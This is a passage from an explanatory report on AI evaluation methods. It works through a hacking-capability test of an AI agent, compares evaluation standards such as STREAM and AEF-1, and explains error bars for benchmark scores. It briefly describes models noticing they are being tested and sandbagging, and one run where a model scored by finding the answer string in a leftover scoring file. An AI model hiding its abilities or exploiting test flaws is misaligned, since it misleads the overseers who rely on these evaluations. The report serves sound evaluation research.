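Contamination would undermine the claim about unfamiliar networks if a model had learned the solutions during training and repeated them. The team searches the web for distinctive names and settings from its networks and finds that three of the networks closely follow public training exercises whose complete solutions are online. The team rebuilds those three with different routes to the database and keeps the search results and both versions.

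Rebuilding solves only part of the problem. According to the February newsletter, Spiesberger and colleagues found widespread contamination, including training on the same kind of task with different questions. A model trained on thousands of hacking exercises may do well on a new exercise and badly on an ordinary office network. The team can also put a unique string, called a canary, in its files so that developers can find and remove leaked copies, but this works only if developers search their training data for the string.

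The model may also detect that it is being tested, since machine names such as "target-01" and the absence of any email are strong clues. It may then hold back, which researchers call sandbagging, and look less capable than it is. Or it may treat the network as an exercise and attack it more readily than it would attack a real company. A greater readiness to attack does little harm to a capability evaluation, where the team wants the model's best effort, but it would invalidate a safety evaluation of whether the model agrees to break into companies.

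The easiest way to check whether the model detected the test is to read its notes. Suppose they mention a test or an exercise in 18 of the 50 runs. The team could compare success in those 18 runs with the other 32, but simpler networks may also look more artificial, so a difference could come from either the network's simplicity or the model's awareness of the test. Building each network in two versions, one bare and one filled with realistic mail and files, would separate these causes better but take much more work. A model can also detect a test without mentioning it in its notes. According to *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute have therefore called for outside evaluators to get white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings.

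The practices the panel accepted for this stage all concern scoring, judges and contamination. They do not include a pilot, and the intrusion team does not run one.

### During the run: logs, changes and failures

For every run, the team records the exact model version, the settings, the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices), the scaffold's configuration, every command, every retry and the full output. If the provider updates the model halfway through, a team without those logs could report one score for two models without noticing. The logs should be complete enough for a third party to reconstruct a run, and a summary written afterwards cannot replace them.

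Evaluators often make changes after a test has begun. For example, a team sees on the second day that the scaffold is cutting off long outputs, so it raises the limit. The fix is reasonable, but it is a deviation from the plan because the early runs took place under worse conditions. The team logs when and why it made the change and which runs came before and after it, then repeats the early runs. Otherwise, a reader comparing this model with the next one might credit the model for an improvement that came from the scaffold.

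Changes of this kind rarely appear in public documents. Reuel and colleagues excluded pilot runs, commitments made before a run and repairs made during it from their reporting platform because published documents were unlikely to describe them. For those practices, readers depend on the evaluator's own records, which the evaluator may never share.

The first count is 12 complete runs out of 50, or 24 percent, just below the developer's threshold. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* warns that an agent may fail because of an ambiguous task or a broken harness (the software that runs the test) rather than a lack of capability, so the team reads the logs of all 50 runs. In six failed runs, the database server had never started, so no attacker could have finished. In two of the 12 successes, the model had found the random string in a scoring file left on its first machine, which the rubric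 excludes. The team fixes both faults and repeats those eight runs, and the model completes five of them. The corrected result is 15 out of 50, or 30 percent, above the threshold.

The team checked both successes and failures, and this affected the score. If it had inspected only the successes, it would have removed two and reported 20 percent. Inspecting only the failures would have left two false successes in the count. A developer hoping for a low score has a motive to stop after checking the successes, so the team should publish the first and corrected counts, with a reason for every repeated run.

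| Outcome | First count | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the intrusion | 10 | 15 |
| Found the string in a leftover file | 2 | 0 |
| Server never started | 6 | 0 |
| Refused | 4 | 4 |
| Used up its budget while still advancing | 9 | 9 |
| Got stuck | 19 | 22 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

The nine runs that used up their budget also limit the claim. If all nine had finished with more computing, the result would have been 48 percent, but the team can't know how many would have. It should therefore state the budget next to the score and, if possible, repeat those runs with a larger one. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* also treats how consistently an agent succeeds as informative in its own right, and averages hide this. Intermittent success may be unacceptable in an office assistant but enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

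Finally, the team describes how the tested model differs from the product. The tested version lacked the filter that blocks requests about hacking, so the 30 percent describes the model's ability rather than what a customer could get from the product.

### Later use and maintenance

An intrusion test can go out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute warned, according to the May newsletter, that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own was doubling about every 4.7 months. At that pace, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year. A network that stops most models today could then be too easy to show differences between good models, a condition known as saturation.

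According to the February newsletter, a study of 60 language-model benchmarks found that half were saturated. The main factors were a benchmark's age and the size of its test set, and keeping the questions private did not reliably prevent saturation. A team with ten secret networks faces the same risk. Secrecy may reduce memorisation, but it does not stop models from getting better at the task, and ten networks are too few to distinguish finely between models near the top of the scale.

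Under the candidate framework, evaluators document how they will update, version and retire a test, and what would trigger a review. The intrusion team plans to build harder networks once any model completes 80 percent of the runs or a network's files leak. It numbers each version and keeps a log of changes so that nobody compares scores from different versions as if the test had stayed the same. It also names a person to handle error reports.

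Teams set their own triggers because *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of developers of AI safety benchmarks, found no established norms for when to retire, revise or supplement a benchmark. Companies often update their internal safety tests continuously, using user logs and the findings of red teams (people who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses), but they rarely document or share these practices. Under the candidate practice, evaluators document their criteria for future use "if any exist", so a team with no criteria could meet it by saying so.

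### Publication: the score, the context and the files

A published score needs enough detail for a reader to tell exactly what it refers to. Reuel and colleagues give the example of GPT-5 scoring 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The firm Artificial Analysis reported that figure as the accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. A different part or version could give another number under the same name. For the intrusion test, the equivalent details are the version of the networks, the group of networks, the scaffold, the budget and the rule for counting a complete run.

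The team then ties its conclusion to the threshold it set at the start. It can report that the model met the developer's criterion for restricting access, with a result of 30 percent against a threshold of 25 percent. This result doesn't show that the model would break into 30 percent of small companies, since the sample included no real companies. If the specialists who reviewed the threat model disagree with the conclusion, the report includes their disagreement.

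Selective publication is harder for outsiders to detect than a badly worded claim. If the developer had the team test three earlier versions of the model, one of which completed 40 percent of the runs, and published only the last result, every figure in the report would still be accurate. The candidate framework therefore has evaluators disclose unreported tests of earlier versions, differences between the tested and released models, and restrictions on what they may publish. A dated register of all runs, ideally kept by somebody other than the developer, would support this disclosure.

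Evaluators also report the cost of computing and staff time, and how actual spending differed from the plan. Readers can use these figures to judge how hard the team tried. For example, if a release decision depends on the test and each run cost 20 dollars, stopping nine runs early because of the budget looks like a poor way to save money.

To allow replication, a team should release its code, environment, scripts and results, or explain what prevents it from doing so. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) argues that the field needs evaluation data that is as detailed as possible, down to the individual item. That is good advice for a mathematics benchmark, but publishing the complete logs of 15 successful attacks from an intrusion test would give criminals worked examples.

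The team can still publish the scoring code, two sample networks that it will not use again, and a table with the outcome, cost and number of completed steps for each of the 50 runs. It can also give the remaining networks to another evaluator, under a confidentiality agreement, to repeat ten runs. Outsiders can then recompute the 30 percent from the table and learn whether someone else got similar results, which they could not do if the team said only that it cannot share details for security reasons. They still have to trust the second evaluator about the unpublished networks.

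### A completed extract for the intrusion test

The entries below follow the candidate framework in shortened form. "Passed" means the practice passed by elimination. A sub-item may have had a different result from its parent practice.

| Candidate practice | Panel result | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and decision | Passed | Developer restricts access at 25% or more complete runs | Memo; hash published before the first run |
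| Construct and claim | Passed | Unaided intrusion, from one password to a copied file, on unfamiliar small-company networks without defenders | Dated definition; map from steps to construct |
| Threat model | Passed | Criminal with basic skills; firm of 50 people; theft of customer records | Scenario with reviewers' comments |
| Metric | Passed | Complete runs out of 50; steps reported separately | Scoring code |
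| Correct answers, with human reference | Passed | On the same five networks: testers 7 of 10, model 13 of 25 | Recruitment criteria, pay, instructions, individual results |
| Rubric and judge | Passed | Program checks the file; model judge marks steps and matched specialists on 46 of 50 | Dated rubric; judge's prompt; both sets of marks |
| Pilot and baselines | Fell short | No pilot: the team finished the networks two days before its access to the model began | Build log; access agreement |
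| Contamination and awareness of the test | Passed | Three networks rebuilt. Awareness only partly checked: notes mention a test in 18 runs, but no time to build realistic versions | Search results; both versions; marked notes |
| Run logs | Passed | Complete for all 50 runs and all repeats | Logs with model and scaffold versions |
| Changes during the run | Passed | Output limit lengthened on day 2; earlier runs repeated | Change log with times and reasons |
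| Failures and constraints | Passed | First count 12 of 50; corrected count 15 of 50; nine runs stopped by the budget | Outcome and reason for each run |
| Future use | Passed | Review at 80% complete runs or after a leak | Version history; named contact |
| Replication | Passed | Code, two networks and run table public; full networks and logs withheld because they could help attackers | Public files; second evaluator's report on ten runs |

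## What do the other main statements and checklists ask for?

The intrusion team worked from one list, but it could have consulted four other sources of guidance. An international network of government institutes has published a consensus statement and a best-practice document. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted practices for benchmark tests. STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and AEF-1 sets conditions for outside evaluators' work. These texts address different people, so an evaluation can meet the requirements of one without meeting those of another.

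### The international network's two texts

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. In December 2025 its members met people from industry in San Diego, alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS, to look for points of agreement on testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which coordinates the network in 2026, published the results in February. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus:

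- specify the objective before developing or running an evaluation
- report methods and choices so that others can repeat the work
- match the model's settings to the question, which may concern its best performance or its performance in ordinary use
- check the quality of the results even when resources are short, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
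- strengthen validity with uncertainty estimates and realistic test conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

Most of these are so general that few evaluators would object to them, but the fifth is more demanding than it seems. Suppose a company runs three biology tests and its model beats the experts on one. If the company reports only an average for its "biology suite", readers won't learn about that result.

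The network published no vote count and no record of dissent, so outsiders can't examine its consensus as they can parts of the Delphi study. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary". According to the same news item, the US member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will continue to advocate for US interests in the network. The members are government bodies, so some points may be missing because one government opposed them.

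The February statement also lists five open questions. Should evaluators use risk models, which explain how a measured ability could lead to harm? What should they do first when money and time are short? Which details should they share? How flexible should report templates be? How should they test whole systems instead of models alone?

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises posts that individual members had published by July on three of these questions. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then start with light testing to see whether to look deeper. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would let evaluators withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards.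 Singapore's institute covers testing whole systems in realistic environments. No member had published a post on the questions about risk models and report templates.

In the same month, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first best-practice document, written for third-party evaluators. *Best Practice* covers only the use of existing automated tests on language models. It has no guidance on building a test, such as the 100 biology questions the company wrote. It also leaves out interpreting the results, tests of safeguards, most questions particular to agents, and studies of how much a model helps people.

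Within that field, the advice is much more concrete than the February statement's. The best example is the rule that evaluators who try several prompts should choose among them on one set of questions and report the score on another. The network describes failing to do this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

A calculation shows why. A score from $n$ questions varies by chance, and if the model has probability $p$ of answering any one question correctly, the typical size of that variation (the standard error) is

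$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

With $p=0.62$ and $n=100$, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Suppose the biology team tries ten prompts that are all equally good. If the ten scores varied independently, the best would average about 69, so reporting only that score would overstate the model's ability by seven points. The real overstatement would be smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions and their scores partly rise and fall together. But the human experts averaged 70, and even a few points of bias matter that close to the company's threshold.

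The network suggests that evaluators start by splitting their questions three ways, with two to five for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for choosing prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. They don't look at the last set while tuning. For the biology test, that could mean 3, 72 and 25 questions. The final score would no longer benefit from a lucky choice of prompt, but with only 25 questions its standard error would double to about 10 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each set matters more. A team with 5,000 questions could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the final score, but a team with 100 would do better to write more, if it can.

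The document also covers easily missed sources of error, such as two cloud providers offering the same model with different context lengths or in a compressed form that performs worse. The network advises evaluators to compare early results with scores from the developer or other published tests, and to investigate large differences. This catches technical faults, but it could also bias an independent test. If evaluators look for faults only when their score differs from the developer's, they will tend to end up with the developer's score. They could reduce this risk by deciding, before they see the comparison, which technical checks to run.

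Other advice overlaps with the 27 practices, including calls for repeated trials, complete logs and a comparison of automated judges with human ones. Evaluators should report results with standard errors or a similar measure of uncertainty, and say when a model mentioned that it was being tested.

The February point about languages and cultures has no matching practice in the July document. One reason may be that the February point concerns safeguards that work differently in different places, and the July document doesn't cover tests of safeguards. The network also sets no minimum. Almost every practice is worded as a "should". An evaluator with few resources, or only four days, can't follow them all, and the document doesn't say which to put first.

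### The NIST draft behind the July document

The July document refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 for more detail on almost every topic. NIST AI 800-2 is a draft on benchmark tests by CAISI, the part of NIST that the US Commerce Secretary had asked to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. In July, the network's links still led to the initial public version. NIST can change the draft after public comment, so evaluators who say they followed it should name the version.

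The network took three principles of test design from the draft: results should be comparable across models, the test should reflect the conditions in which people will use the model, and the cost should stay under control. The draft also covers elicitation, which it calls performance optimisation.

Comparability and elicitation can conflict. Suppose model A scores 62 and model B scores 58 with the same prompt, but each team then finds the best prompt for its model, and the scores become 64 and 71. A hospital already committed to the original prompt should choose A, while a government that wants to know which model could do more harm should worry about B. Under the network's July document, scoring stays identical in every case, but prompts and settings can vary when the aim is to find a model's best performance. Evaluators then have to say which aim they had, or readers may mistake the best-prompt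 scores for a comparison with the same prompt.

The close match between NIST's draft and the network's consensus is weak evidence that both are right, because CAISI wrote the draft, hosted the San Diego meeting that led to the consensus, and belongs to the network. NIST also noted that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts.

### STREAM: what a developer should disclose

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is written for developers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) focuses first on chemical and biological benchmarks. Its eight authors include staff of SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, and researchers from Stanford University and GovAI, a centre for AI governance. They developed the standard with 23 experts.

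McCaslin and colleagues want the public to learn what an evaluation tests, how the evaluators conducted it and how the result affected decisions. The company with the biology test published only the model's score and the experts' average. It would also have to explain what kind of dangerous work the 100 questions relate to. It would have to publish the prompts, the number of attempts, the grading method and the experts' backgrounds. Finally, it would have to disclose its rule that a model at expert level gets extra safeguards, so that readers could see that a gap of eight points had decided the release.

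STREAM has two grades, a minimum and full credit. Under an invented criterion for the human comparison, for example, a developer might earn the minimum by reporting that 12 people with doctorates in biology took the test. For full credit, it would also report how it recruited them, how long they had, whether they could search the web and how widely their scores varied. Readers would learn the experts' qualifications from the minimum, and the extra details would let them judge whether a score of 62 would still fall below the experts' level if somebody repeated the comparison.

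Two grades give a developer credit for partial disclosure, which is useful when some details are dangerous or confidential. They also make it easy to add up credits, and a total can mislead. A report that earns full credit for describing its questions and none for elicitation could tie with one that meets the minimum on both. For a test of dangerous capability, the second report is probably more useful, because weak elicitation can make the score meaningless. Readers should look at the separate grades before any total.

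STREAM has a criterion on pre-registration, although the Delphi panel did not accept preregistering the design for its list. Because STREAM concerns model reports, it doesn't help an outside evaluator who needs more days or better access. Its first version concerns benchmarks, but some of the best evidence about biological risk could come from studies in which volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model.

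### AEF-1 and the terms of independent work

Outside evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves and for the companies that give them access. The AI Evaluator Forum, which the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, published version 1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes AEF-1 as both a standard and a checklist. Dave and colleagues list the forum's eight founding members, which include METR, SecureBio, RAND and a group at Princeton University. They also note that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

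*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for independent evaluation. An evaluator needs at least to be free to send the model its own questions, and ideally to have access to the model's internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must control the evaluation's scope and methods and the presentation of the results.

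SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard in its own biosecurity tests. It asks for the model in a form close to the product, and for a version without safety filters or safety training so that it can measure what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards. It discloses whether the developer paid for the work and never accepts payment that depends on the result. If access was insufficient, SecureBio must say so in its public report, as it did for OpenAI's Astra model.

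SecureBio has also set rules for deletions. A developer sees the report before publication and may point out confidential business information, but may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions, which helps readers because they usually can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a server address or the main finding.

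SecureBio lists several additions to AEF-1, including practices that concern the quality of the tests. It keeps some tasks entirely private, checks whether models do better on the tasks it has shared, and publishes corrections.

The most detailed public criticism concerns funding and personnel ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argued in November that many of the forum's twelve members depend on funding from the effective altruism movement and share staff and board members with one another and with industry. People involved in the project then pointed him to AEF-1. He responded in December with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which concluded that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest were full of loopholes.

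The AEF-1 checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals' disclosure rules usually cover a longer period, and PNAS, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which the answer was no even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He also describes a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

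Another loophole is that AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so, even though a rival would benefit from a harsh report. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the case shows only a possible conflict.

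He also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with the promise of future access, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The access problem is probably the hardest to fix. A company can influence an evaluator that hopes to test its next model, even without a contract. Longer disclosure forms would not remove that pressure, but guaranteed access to later models might.

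AEF-1 partly makes up for its narrow question about employment with a general condition that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A job offer from the company under test is plainly such a conflict, but people filling in a checklist tend to answer the questions in front of them. Supporters of the standard could also argue that banning recent employees would deprive evaluators of a lot of expertise, because few people understand frontier models well without having worked at a company that builds them. That is a reason to require disclosure instead of a ban, not a reason to keep the question narrow. The forum could keep its experts and close most of the gap by asking about the past four years, current job talks and consulting work.

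The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 goes further in one respect. It states that no frontier AI company, including rivals of the company under test, should own or govern an embedded evaluator. The letter allows a small investment and covers only evaluators who work inside a company.

AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator that already has enough access for somebody to assess, but many potential evaluators never get that much. Adan and colleagues raise this problem after examining documents on twelve African evaluation projects and on three joint tests by the international network. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. Across the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control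 the computing, funding and model access behind it had partial independence at most.

The twelve projects are a small sample of visible work, and public documents may omit who ran which model. Still, the finding affects how readers should treat the network's consensus, because all ten members endorsed practices such as repeated trials and extensive elicitation but differ in their ability to carry them out.

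### How the texts compare

The table compares these texts with the 27 practices. The row for the July document also covers the NIST draft it builds on.

| Text | Whom it addresses | What it governs | Uncertainty estimates | Advance plan | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluation Consensus (27 practices) | Anyone who runs an evaluation | Conduct and reporting | Expected, or explain | Objective and scoring rules in advance; preregistered design fell short | Explain each skipped practice |
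| Network's February statement | Evaluators in general | Conduct and reporting | Expected | Objective only | Justify choices; no rule for skipped practices |
| Network's July document, with NIST AI 800-2 | Third-party evaluators using existing tests | Mostly conduct | Expected | Objective and construct; separate questions for the final score | Document changes and discarded settings; no rule for skipped practices |
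| STREAM | Developers who publish model reports | Reporting | Disclosure only | Has a criterion on pre-registration | Missing details cost credit |
| AEF-1 | Third-party evaluators and the companies they test | Operating conditions and disclosure | Left to the evaluator | Left to the evaluator | State insufficient access; say whether redactions matter |

The texts agree on more than the table can show. Evaluators should know what they want to measure before they start, record what they did to get the model's best performance, and publish enough for an outsider to interpret the score. This agreement is less impressive because some of the same people worked on more than one text. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that its staff contributed to both STREAM and AEF-1, and SecureBio's staff also worked on both. A few dozen people have written much of the guidance in this field,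 and they may overlook the same problems.

The Delphi panel and the network disagree about preparation. Piloting and held-back data are two of the five candidates that fell short in the Delphi study, yet the network wants evaluators to start with small runs and to set aside questions for the final score. Part of the difference comes from scope, because the panel had to give piloting a single rating for both automated benchmarks, where a small run may take minutes, and studies with human volunteers, where a pilot may take weeks. The purpose of held-back data also differs. The panel's candidate guards against tuning a model to the test, while the network mainly wants to stop evaluators from fitting their own prompts to the questions. An evaluator running an existing benchmark should probably follow the network on both points, since they require little extra work there.

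Openness can also conflict with keeping tests private. The network's February statement calls for enough detail to let others replicate the reported results. SecureBio reports only overall statistics on its private tests so that developers can't identify single tasks and train models to pass them. Canada's advice on selective disclosure allows this, but outsiders still have to trust the overall statistics.

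The advice on short deadlines can also support two different accounts of the same test. An evaluator with four days could cite the French institute to defend a light test as sensible prioritisation, and could also cite AEF-1 to call the access inadequate. Both statements can be true, but they assign responsibility differently. A test kept small by the evaluator's own budget reflects the evaluator's choice, but if the company under test allowed only four days, the limit was the company's choice and the evaluator should say so in the report.

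The largest gap these documents share is guidance on evaluating agents. The review behind the 27 practices left agents out, STREAM began with benchmarks, and the July document refers readers elsewhere for agent-specific problems. AEF-1 applies to the intrusion test if the team is independent, but it gives little guidance on judging the quality of the simulated networks. The network plans to address agents next. Until it does, people evaluating agents, the systems that now cause the most concern, have to assemble their own guidance from several drafts and papers.

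### A record with blanks, or a list with explanations?

*Evaluation Cards*, the paper whose literature review supplied the Delphi panel's candidates, also offers an alternative to the checklist. Its reporting format is a set of fields for the details of an evaluation, and users may leave any field empty without justifying the gap.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues argue that checklists burden evaluators and that few evaluators use them. The Delphi panel agreed on 73 sub-items. If an evaluator spent five minutes on each, one evaluation would take about six hours, and a model report with 40 evaluations would take more than 240. A company might decline to do that much work, and the public would then learn nothing. It might also give the job to someone who pastes the same vague sentence into every box.

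Outsiders can also fill in a permissive record from published documents without the developer's help, which may matter more than the time saved. A student could enter the model version, benchmark and score for hundreds of evaluations and show, for example, that nearly all of them lack a description of the human comparison group. Outsiders can't complete a checklist that requires explanations for skipped practices, because only the evaluators know why they skipped them.

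Someone who prefers checklists could answer that much of the burden is repetition, since the model version, the safeguards and the names of the evaluators are often the same throughout a model report. If half of the answers carried over from the first evaluation to the others, the 240 hours would fall to about 125. France's advice to begin with the decision would also help, because an evaluator could answer in full for the tests that decide a release and briefly for the rest. Evaluators would also write less if a checklist required them to explain only their departures instead of describing everything.

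The stronger reply is that a blank field can have several explanations. Suppose the record of the biology test doesn't give the number of prompts. The team may have tried one prompt and not wanted to admit it, tried 30 and forgotten to mention them, or kept the 30 secret because they help to defeat safeguards. The first possibility would make the score much less reassuring than the others, but the reader can't tell which explanation is true unless the team adds a sentence saying why the field is blank.

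Blanks also distort any summary of the record. If 40 of 100 developers fill in this field and report an average of eight prompts, we can't assume that the other 60 also tried about eight, because those who tried only one have the least reason to report it. The average may even improve as more developers leave the field empty. Evaluators can also refuse to answer a checklist or answer it untruthfully, but a refusal is at least visible when everyone is supposed to reply.

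Low use is the more serious objection to checklists, and a defender could blame it on the lack of consequences for skipping them. If no buyer, regulator or journal asks for a completed list, a busy team will skip it, however short it is. The same team would probably ignore a permissive record too. That record can continue without the team because outsiders maintain it, but they can enter only what developers have already published. This leaves out most pilot runs and mid-run repairs, which outsiders can often learn about only from the evaluator.

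The two designs could share one form. Each field would accept either an answer or one of four reasons: not done, not relevant, withheld, or not found in public documents. Outsiders filling in the form would use the last reason, and the developer could later replace it with an answer or one of the other three. Only "not done" and "withheld" would need a further sentence. A developer could still choose not to fill in the form, and readers would then see a column of fields marked "not found in public documents" beside its name.

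## What does a missing confidence interval hide, and when may it be left out?

The company with the biology test treated its model as below expert level because it scored 62 percent and the experts averaged 70. But with only 100 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval around the model's score runs from about 52 to 72 percent, so the model may be as good as the experts. The experts' average is uncertain too. Readers can't work any of this out from the model report, which doesn't even give the number of questions.

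A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repetitions of a test, produces intervals containing the true value 95 percent of the time. The meaning of the interval therefore depends on what counts as repeating the test.

### What changes when somebody repeats a test

The company's biology score would probably change if it wrote 100 new questions, collected fresh answers to the old ones, used a different grader or tried another prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise, and the variation from the model's random outputs prediction noise. Evaluators usually calculate a standard error from the spread of scores across questions. This standard error covers both kinds of noise, even if the model answers each question only once. It mostly leaves out variation from the grader and the prompt, because they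 were the same for every question.

| Source of variation | Does the usual standard error cover it? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Yes, if they are independent and resemble the wider set | Compare scores across questions |
| Random model outputs | Yes | Ask each question several times |
| Grader | Random slips only, not general leniency | Have several graders score the same answers |
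| Prompt and set-up | No | Try several reasonable prompts or scaffolds |

Adding questions doesn't solve the last two problems. If a grader gives five points too many on average, going from 100 questions to 10,000 narrows the interval to a tenth of its width but leaves the score about five points too high.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured these effects on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, one of the organisations Messing works with. Three language models judged 141 answers. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7 percent. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5 percent. In this test and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53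 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were roughly two to three times as wide.

The pattern was different on MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge. The choice of questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance there, and all prompt effects together for 2.7 percent. Evaluators therefore can't assume they know the largest source of error, and Messing recommends a small pilot with several prompts and judges to find it. For AILuminate, he projected that three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost.

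Three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges in general differ. The corrected interval is also too wide for an evaluator who cares only about one fixed panel's verdict, as Messing acknowledges. But the usual interval is clearly too narrow to support a claim that a model is safe by any reasonable judge's standards.

### From a score to an interval

Much of the current practice goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A few developers had already published intervals, including Meta for its Llama 3 models, but Miller, who works at Anthropic, collected the formulas and showed evaluators how to use them. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If each answer is right or wrong, the standard error follows from the same formula as in the example of the ten prompts, and the 95 percent interval around a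 score $\hat p$ is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\times SE .$$

For 80 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}=0.04$, and the 95 percent confidence interval is about 72 to 88 percent. Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets under each score, along with the number of questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, each about one laboratory protocol. A model that misunderstands the protocol will tend to get all five wrong. If $m$ is the size of a group and $\rho$ the correlation between scores within it, the variance grows by the factor

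$$1+(m-1)\rho .$$

With $m=5$ and $\rho=0.5$, the factor is 3. The standard error rises from 0.04 to about 0.07, and the interval widens to about 66–94 percent. The 100 questions then give about as much information as 33 independent ones.

Effects of this size occur in real tests. Using Anthropic's models, Miller compared the two calculations on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The simple standard error was 0.44 points and the one that allowed for groups was 1.34. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into many languages, the standard error almost doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only a tenth. Because the correction varies this much between tests, evaluators need to calculate it from their own data.

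The correction also matters for the intrusion test, in which the model completed 15 of 50 runs against a threshold of 25 percent. If the team treats the runs as independent, the interval is 17 to 43 percent. But the team ran the test five times on each of ten networks. With a correlation of 0.5 within networks, the interval widens to 8 to 52 percent, and even that is a rough estimate because there are only ten networks. The developer should still restrict access, because the rule it wrote before the test applies to the observed score. But it shouldn't claim that the test showed the model's true rate is above 25 percent.

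The team could do more runs on each network, but extra runs would soon add little. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from zero to one across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The intrusion team would probably learn more from ten new networks than from another 50 runs on the old ones.

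Some evaluators instead lower the temperature so that the model gives its most likely answer each time. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that setting. In his example with true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance was already 1/4, so the evaluators gain no precision and are now testing a model that behaves differently.

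### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly (80 percent) and model B answers 380 (76 percent). Their intervals, about 76 to 84 percent and 72 to 80 percent, overlap. If the evaluators treat the two scores as independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 9 points, and they can't tell which model is better.

They would be throwing away information, because both models answered the same questions. On 360 questions both were right and on 80 both were wrong, and these 440 questions don't favour either model. Model A alone was right on 40 and model B alone on 20. If $b$ and $c$ are those last two counts and $n$ is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

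$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} .$$

This gives 1.5 points instead of 2.6, and an interval for the difference of about 1 to 7 points. Model A is probably better. The paired comparison works because difficult questions tend to be difficult for both models, so much of the luck in choosing questions cancels out. An outsider can't do this calculation from two published scores, even with their intervals, so developers need to release the result for each question, or at least the paired difference and its standard error.

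Small tests are imprecise even with pairing. Miller calculated that evaluators need 969 independent questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of three points, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. This figure rests on plausible assumptions about how much the two models' scores vary and agree. A benchmark of 100 questions is unlikely to confirm the gains of two or three points that developers often announce.

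### Ten attempts at a network range

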